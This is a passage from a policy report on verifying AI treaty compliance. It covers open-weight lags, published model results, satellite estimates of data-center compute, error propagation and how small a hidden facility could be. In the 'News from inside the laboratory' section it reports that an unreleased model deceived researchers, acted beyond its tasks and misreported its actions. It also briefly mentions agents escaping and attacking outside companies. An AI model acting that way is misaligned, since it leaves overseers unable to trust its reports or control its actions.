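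The weights reveal much less about how a developer made a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Closed models are no better documented. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI gave no information about the main sources of the data it licensed. A foreign state can therefore find out what a published model does without learning whether its developer could soon make a much better one.

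Publication also makes the model's uses harder to see, since nobody can monitor the copies that people run on private machines.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best models usually have closed weights, so published weights show what the frontier looked like some time ago. The longer this delay, the less a state can learn about the frontier by studying published models in its own laboratory.

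Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. It will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes one, so an estimate made just after a major open release looks better for open models than one made just before.

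Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap since January 2026 on a general index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and dates the closed models that GLM-5.3 had caught up with by October. AISI compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on hacking tasks. Mozilla looked at the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests, eight of which have questions that their makers keep private.

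| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at publication, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
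| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lead of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some of the smaller estimates overrate open models. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score then overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. AISI, however, thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models because its staff did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

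None of these estimates includes private models, which nobody outside the company can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. A state that studies K3.1 Pro is thus at least two months behind the November frontier, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much larger the gap is.

### Results from a model nobody else can use

Companies sometimes show what an unreleased model can do by publishing its work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

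In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made at least some progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. Without the total, the 372 successes would be much harder to interpret, because they could have come from 500 problems or from 100,000. Outsiders can count the manuscripts, but they have to rely on OpenAI for the number of failures.

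Outsiders can check the successes themselves. In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought after expert feedback that at least five were likely correct, but had to accept that one it had been confident about was wrong. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45 percent of the October manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check every step of the proof. A foreign mathematician can run that check without trusting OpenAI.

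Developers can also publish a model's results before they release the model. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* describes ten results that OpenAI published on August 1 from an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so rival governments had evidence of the model's mathematical ability about a month before they could test it.

A proof does not show how much computing went into finding it, or who found it. In principle, a state could present the work of its best mathematicians as a model's output, to make rivals think it was further ahead. This would be hard to do with hundreds of manuscripts at once but easy with one famous theorem. Proofs also reveal little about a model's ability to find security flaws, which a treaty is likely to cover. A model that proves theorems may be good at this too, since both tasks require long chains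 of exact reasoning, but a foreign government would have to guess how good.

### News from inside the laboratory

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report, summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authority and the other whether it reported what it had done (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*,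 Kanchwala, 2026).

For a foreign government, this was unusually early and specific news about a model that had never left the company, and it came before the planned release date. The government learned that the model existed, that OpenAI had expected it to work with less human help than GPT-6 Astra, and that it was harder to control. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the control problem even from a public release, because a model may behave well in short tests and badly in long tasks.

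But the government could not check any of it. Other outlets largely repeated the Journal's account, so the number of articles adds little confidence. The reports do not include the model's size or whether OpenAI's own staff kept using it. The model's deception of its testers also does not show how capable it was, because weak models can deceive testers too.

Jain spoke to the Journal openly, so the story was at least partly a disclosure. A real leak may contain things the developer would rather hide, but somebody has to be willing to take the risk of leaking, and foreign officials will wonder whether the leak is genuine or planted.

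### When the developer has nothing to gain

Most of these signals benefited the company that sent them. Moonshot attracts users by publishing weights, and OpenAI's proofs advertise its models. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, though embarrassing, let OpenAI show that it enforces its safety standards. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was different, because the agents attacked outside companies, which might have gone public themselves.

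A secret government project would have no customers to attract. Its staff could go to prison for talking to a reporter, and it could keep its proofs and software classified. If it used a model to break into foreign networks, the victims might notice the attack without learning that a model was used.

How much a government can infer from silence therefore depends on who is silent. Suppose it puts the chance that a rival has a far stronger unreleased model at 20 percent, and $s$ is the chance that such a model would have produced some public sign by now. If no sign has appeared, the chance that the model exists falls to

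$$\frac{0.2(1-s)}{0.2(1-s)+0.8}.$$

For a company that publishes nearly all its achievements, $s$ might be 90 percent, and silence would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 2 percent. For a secret project, $s$ might be 5 percent, and silence would lower the estimate only to about 19 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a verifier can take some comfort from such a company's silence and almost none from a ministry's.

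A sudden drop in publications or releases can be more revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. If a state moved the best researchers of a well-known AI company into a classified program, foreigners might notice that the company's releases had slowed, but they might also misread the reason. If the press had not explained why GPT-6.1 Astra never appeared, a rival could have suspected either a technical failure or a secret sale to the military. A project that had been secret from the start would not cause a visible drop.

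Public models give rivals a minimum estimate of what a secret project could achieve. A government program would probably recruit from the same companies and use similar methods, so if Moonshot can build K3.1 Pro, the Chinese state can presumably get something at least as good. The estimate helps a rival plan its defenses, but it does not help a verifier establish whether the state has broken a promise, because the same companies would release the same models whether or not a secret project existed.

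The shape of the observability curve thus depends on the owner's motives:

| Stage | A company that wants customers | A state project that wants secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and large data centers | Easy to see | Fairly easy to see, unless the sites are small or disguised |
| Training run | Little beyond announcements and leaks | Almost nothing |
| Finished but unreleased model | Little, apart from published results and press reports | Almost nothing |
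| Model on public offer | Much, because anyone can test it | No such stage |
| Use | Public products, but not private use of published weights | Almost nothing, unless a victim traces an attack |

For a commercial developer, observability falls from the factories to the training run, stays low while the finished model sits on the company's servers, and rises sharply when the company offers the model to the public. Publishing the weights raises observability further but makes later uses harder to follow. For a secret state project, observability falls in the same way but never rises again. The objection therefore holds for most of the models that people use today, but not for those that would be hardest to verify under a treaty.

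## How much a data center reveals about a model

When a state never releases its best model, foreign governments have to judge the project largely by its buildings. People who favor focusing on physical inputs think the buildings reveal a good deal, because analysts can use satellite images to estimate what chips are inside and then how large a model those chips could train. Others, who would rather check computations or test models, reply that this estimate depends on too many guesses.

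An analyst starts with the cooling equipment, estimates the site's electrical power and the type and number of chips, and guesses who uses them. To estimate how much computing went into training a particular model, the analyst also has to guess what share of the site the training run occupied, how long it lasted and how fully it used the chips. The model's abilities also depend on the training method and on how much computing users devote to each answer.

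### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers, which it estimated to cover 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts turn a picture into a number. AI chips give off so much heat that most operators put cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. The analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, which gives

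$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}.$$

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting.

In theory, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. For seven cooling towers at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's model gave 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implied about 212. Only two cases allowed such a direct check, and the model did very well in both. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's output was between 77 and 118 percent of it. Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.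 This may be a little optimistic, because Epoch AI used the same reference figures to tune the model. The owners of these sites also weren't trying to mislead anyone, whereas a state violating a treaty would be.

Having several sources helps when estimating a data center's power. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Some came from direct reports of the site's power capacity, but an analyst studying a secretive country might have only a picture of the site.

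Mistaking the type of cooling can ruin the estimate. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they could easily have missed one that inflated the figure by half. Some buildings also have little visible equipment to count, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

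### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips at a site is the site's power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network. This calculation requires knowing the type of chip, which owners often don't announce. Epoch AI usually infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied these methods to a campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably do not house powerful AI chips. They estimated that four buildings in the other zones could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Three of these were already running. In one satellite image, colored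 "ghosts" around the fans showed that they were turning, and another seemed to show water vapor above a tower.

Huawei's chip sales suggested that the three buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the estimated total was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

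The estimate also depends on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power in use at 170 megawatts by multiplying the buildings' capacity by a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent, which applies to the whole Horinger development zone. If Huawei's own three buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

Google's site in Omaha has 1.4 times as much power as Horinger but about 2.5 times as much computing capacity, because its chips do more work per watt. The figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* also show how much the buildings at one site can differ:

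| Site or building | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, three buildings | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Omaha, three buildings | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Omaha, building 1 (opened 2024) | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha, building 3 (opened 2026) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| Omaha, building 5 (forecast for 2028) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

Buildings 1 and 3 have the same power, but building 3 has 2.8 times the computing capacity. If the forecast is right, building 5 will have ten times the capacity of building 1. Google could also replace the chips in building 1 with newer ones without changing the cooling towers, and satellite images would not show the upgrade. An analyst who knows what Google is buying can account for this, but a secret stockpile of smuggled chips would be harder to account for.

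### Who uses the chips

The owner of the chips may not be the one training models on them. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, although Google owns both the chips and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. Horinger probably serves many customers. A satellite picture cannot show whether one developer uses the whole campus or a thousand companies each use a small part.

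The same problem affects estimates for whole countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates that both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. This is mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in or how much computing Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

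The United States has begun to regulate remote use. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires companies to have a license to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the aim was to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

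According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, these would take 38 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the strictest proposed cap on a training run. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among them. It also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

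License applications should give the US government information about users that it could not get from satellites. But the rule depends on what the supplier knows, and a front company could hide the real customer. Other governments may not see the applications.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a developer uses a quarter of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents for one training run, at 40 percent of full speed, for 90 days. The run would total

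$$20{,}250 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^6) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

An outside analyst would have to guess the share, the speed and the duration. Suppose each guess has an 80 percent error factor $f$, meaning that there is an 80 percent chance that the truth lies between the estimate divided by $f$ and the estimate multiplied by $f$. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Because the quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and the combined factor is approximately

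$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + \dots + (\ln f_n)^2}.$$

In the table, the factor for power comes from Epoch AI, and the other five are round numbers for illustration. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP.

| Quantity | Error factor | Combined factor, independent errors | Combined factor, all errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
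| Chip type | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Share of the site | 3 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Utilization | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Duration | 2 | 4.3 | 19 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 6.2 | 57 |

The factor of 1.7 for the chips in a building is realistic. It covers 80 percent of cases. To cover 90 percent, it would have to be about 2, which would make the top of the range about four times the bottom. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for Horinger also spans a factor of about four.

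When the analyst estimates the FLOP of the run, the factor grows to 4.3, and the 80 percent range extends from $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{26}$. The analyst can conclude that the run probably passed the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but can't tell whether it passed $10^{26}$.

Better satellite pictures would hardly help, because even knowing the power exactly would reduce the final factor only from 6.2 to 6.0. If inspectors counted every chip, it would fall to 5.7. Learning what share of the site the run used would reduce it to 4.3, but this requires records or informants. A verifier who only wants an upper bound on the computation can assume that one run used the whole site.

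The calculation understates the uncertainty if the errors have a common cause. An analyst who wrongly believes that a site belongs to a country's leading laboratory will tend to assume that it has the newest chips, that one run occupies most of them, and that the engineers use them efficiently. Several estimates will then be too high. If every pair of errors in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor would rise from 6.2 to 23. If all six estimates were wrong by their full factors in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 57. Some errors may instead offset one another. A run on a small share of the site is likely to take longer, and a correlation of -0.5 between share and duration would reduce the combined factor from 6.2 to 5.0.

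Shared errors also limit what an analyst can gain by studying more sites. If a country has 16 equal data centers and the errors are independent, an error of a factor of 1.7 at each site shrinks to a factor of roughly 1.14 for the national total. But if the analyst has overrated the Ascend 910C, they will overestimate every Huawei site, and the total, by the same proportion. Comparisons are more reliable because an error in a chip's rating cancels out when the analyst compares two sites that use that chip, or estimates how fast one of them is growing.

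### What an exact FLOP count would leave open

Suppose the developer opens its records and inspectors establish the exact FLOP of the run. They would still be uncertain about how much ability the developer got from each FLOP. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this uncertainty with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score $y$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training computation $C$:

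$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \text{constant} + 0.79\,\log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}.$$

The last three terms represent progress shared by the whole field, the developer's skill, and traits specific to the model. On this estimate, ten times as much computation would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. The combined error factor of 6.2 in the Horinger example would mean that a model with a predicted score of 50 percent could plausibly score from 35 to 65 percent.

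Computation explained only 32 percent of the differences in score across all 809 models. Even after Mertens and colleagues controlled for developer and release period, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much computation as those at the 90th to reach the same score. If the less efficient of two such models scored 50 percent, the other would score about 78 percent with the same computation. A 41-fold spread is roughly a factor of 6.4 in each direction from the middle, so the illustrative factor of 3 seems too small. Using 6.4 instead would make the combined error in the Horinger example a factor of about 11.

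For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to computation. This is the strongest evidence for treating large data centers as a guide to ability, but it comes from comparing the top model of an early period, Llama 2 70B, with that of a later one, GPT-4.5. The computation behind the top models grew almost 5,000-fold between the two, enough to outweigh any difference in efficiency. Two rival states might differ in computation by only a factor of three or ten, in which case the more efficient developer could easily have the better model. Even within a single company, the larger run does not always produce the better model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model.

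### Better algorithms and data

Efficiency also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a tenfold fall each year when all training is included, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the computation needed to match an existing ability, and suggests that it falls 16- to 60-fold each year. That estimate relies partly on subjective weights, but catch-up is the relevant measure for a treaty meant to keep a known dangerous ability from spreading.

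| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Computation that would do the work of $10^{25}$ FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 2.8 times | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 times (80 percent range 2 to 50) | $10^{23}$ FLOP ($4 \times 10^{21}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$) |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 times | $3 \times 10^{21}$ to $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |

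Treaty negotiators could lower a FLOP limit on a fixed schedule if they knew how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. But that reduction could be anywhere from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so after two years they would not know whether to divide the limit by 4 or by 2,500.

Much of the progress may come from better training data, which satellite images can't show. Some of it may also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in one of $3 \times 10^{16}$. If this pattern holds for other improvements, someone with a small hidden cluster would gain less from them than a large laboratory would, and FLOP limits would stay useful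 for longer. The experiments were tiny by current standards, though, and Mertens and colleagues found that small models had also improved greatly. The smallest amount of computation with which any major developer reached a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Some stages of training now add much more ability per FLOP than others. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems the model attempts. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, whose models fall under compute thresholds. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of hard science questions and o1-high scored 77 percent, although the extra training probably took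 less than a tenth of the computation used for pre-training. Some of this gain came from letting o1-high think for longer.

A verifier could try to solve the problem by giving reinforcement learning more weight in the total, but nobody knows the right weight. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, note that the results of post-training follow less regular patterns than those of pre-training and depend heavily on each experiment's setup.

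Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another (its teacher), makes it unclear whose computation to count. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance while using 3 percent of the teacher's training computation. The teacher can also belong to another company. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced, so some of the computation behind phi-4 went into training GPT-4o. If a developer trains a model on the outputs of one from another country, the most important data center may be outside the developer's country.

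### Inference

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how large a training run would match the gain from extra computing at the time of use. If $C$ is the computation used for training and the user multiplies the normal computation per question by $m$, then

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{effective}} = \log_{10} C + 0.7\,\log_{10} m.$$

A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and given 10,000 times the normal computation would therefore perform like one trained with nearly $10^{27}$ FLOP, because $24 + 0.7 \times 4 = 26.8$. The strictest proposed cap on training would allow this model, even though it would perform almost as well as a model trained at the loosest proposed cap.

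Ord does not expect extra computation to help with every task. It helps most where the model can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods stop helping beyond a certain point. A user who uses 100 times as much computation on each task can also run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips.

Developers can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, so the largest data center becomes less informative, as Ord points out. A national chip count becomes more informative, because developers can use spare chips to improve a model's answers.

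H100-equivalents, the usual unit of computing capacity, are less suitable for inference than for training. They compare how fast chips do arithmetic, but inference often depends just as much on how quickly memory can supply the data. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li reports that raw computing speed grew only 2.6 times over the same period. An analyst who measured inference capacity in H100-equivalents would therefore have substantially underestimated its growth.

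### How much a difference in computation matters

Some researchers think that errors in estimating computation will matter less as models grow. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

Ten times as much computation removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor of 1.7, so each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. If they are right, an analyst could misjudge the computation used in a large run by a factor of six and still be only slightly wrong about the model. But the largest data centers would then also be a poor guide to who has dangerous abilities, because smaller ones would produce models almost as good.

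Small differences in accuracy can still matter in long tasks. A model that gets 95 percent of steps right will complete a task of 20 independent steps 36 percent of the time, while one that gets 98 percent right will complete it 67 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, where models can learn things that are not in human text.

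### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism but say that thresholds have a more modest purpose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes them as a way to select potentially dangerous models for closer examination. If a test will follow, a FLOP count does not have to predict what a model can do. Epoch AI and its coauthors add that developers decide roughly how much computation to use before training begins, so a regulator can know before a model exists whether to examine it. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the AI Act's threshold, a manageable number to test.

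If a filter of this kind selects a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, so Pistillo and Villalobos propose corrections for methods that save computation. If a developer has used distillation, for example, regulators should assume that it may have reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten. They would then treat a student model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP as if it had used $10^{25}$. Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to take account of unusually heavy inference. These corrections work when a company has to describe its methods to a regulator, but they are little use to an analyst with a satellite picture, who cannot tell whether a run used distillation.

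An analyst can still use the picture to decide which sites to inspect if the cutoff allows for the errors. Suppose inspectors want to examine any site where a developer may have trained a model equivalent to $10^{26}$ FLOP at typical efficiency. Under the Horinger example's assumptions, a site would need about 129,000 H100-equivalents for the best estimate to reach that level. With a combined error factor of 6.2, inspectors would have to visit every site above about 21,000 H100-equivalents to keep the chance of such a run below one in ten at each site they skipped. If the errors were correlated and the factor were 23, the cutoff would fall to about 5,600. Many of the additional sites would be ordinary commercial data centers, whose owners would have to admit inspectors because the estimate is imprecise.

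## How small a hidden facility can be

A rule that inspectors should visit every site above 5,600 H100-equivalents is useful only if they can find sites that small. Large data centers can be recognized by their cooling equipment, but sites with fewer chips need less of it, and at some size the building looks like any other. The case for relying on inputs therefore depends on whether someone could still break the agreement using a facility too small to recognize.

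### Four sizes of facility

Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities of four sizes and ask what would distinguish each from the buildings around it. The table's data center counts come from a 2023 estimate they use, which probably misses many private and Chinese sites. The power figures exclude electricity for cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | What else looks similar |
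|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Large outdoor installations | A small part of the figure below | Heavy industry, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Factories, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
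| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but needs cooling equipment normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents would normally use the same kind of chillers as a hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and uses a kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

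Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested how well a software classifier could recognize data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). This is the main evidence that detection falls sharply at around 10 megawatts, and it is weak. A classifier that could spot half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

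Searching a whole country is harder than classifying a sample, because false alarms add up. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). A program that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would send inspectors to 59,000 of them.

Public researchers also work mostly with much larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mainly covers facilities of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signs. Epoch AI acknowledges it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. Its analysts usually learn of a data center from an announcement, a news story or an existing database before they look for it in satellite images. For example, a newspaper article led them to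 Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. A secret project would try to avoid leaving such leads.

All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the facility. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

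### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators can also start from the number of chips that manufacturers have sold and try to account for all of them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported in November 2025 that Epoch AI's database of sites had 15 percent coverage. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the chips the database doesn't cover are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has added yet, but it wouldn't cover the chips in a hidden facility either.

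Owners are easier to trace than locations, and Epoch AI had matched over three-quarters of the world's chips to a company. In the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the remaining 3.36 million chips, excluding China's 1.12 million, belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

These figures come from financial records, because nobody has counted the chips. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported revenue and divides it among customers using analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending. The method works well for identifying who leads the industry but is too imprecise for finding a hidden cluster. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google's holdings of its own custom chips are between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.4 million is larger than China's entire recorded stock. The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips, which one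 estimate put at more than 100,000 in 2024 alone.

Inspectors with legal powers could do much better, because they could demand invoices and compare them with the chips on site. They could also ask who bought the other specialized equipment that data centers need, as Baker and colleagues suggest. But they would still have to find the chips. An owner's address does not reveal where the chips are, and Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers use chips owned by others.

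### What a small facility could do

Whether a facility of 1,000 chips matters depends on the agreement's limit. At the 40 percent of full speed assumed earlier, a facility with $N$ chips needs

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \text{ seconds}$$

to complete a training run of $C$ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
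| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed caps on training. The strictest is the draft treaty's $10^{24}$ FLOP, another is $10^{25}$, and two are $10^{27}$. Existing laws use thresholds in the same range to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP in the European Union and $10^{26}$ in California.

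Satellites can give reasonable assurance that no one is breaking the loosest limit, $10^{27}$ FLOP, because a violator would need close to 100,000 chips to reach it within a year. They are nearly useless for checking the strictest limit, which 100 chips could break in less than ten months. For a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, their usefulness depends on how long a violator is willing to wait, since 1,000 chips could reach it in 290 days.

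Some proposals also limit a facility's speed. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan for preventing superintelligence, would forbid facilities faster than $10^{19}$ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) and require a license above $10^{17}$ (about 100 H100s). Satellites could therefore help enforce the ban, but not help find people operating without a license.

A violator cannot wait forever, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods may finish sooner. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

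$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I},$$

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates $T$ is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, Rahman estimates that it would be about two years.

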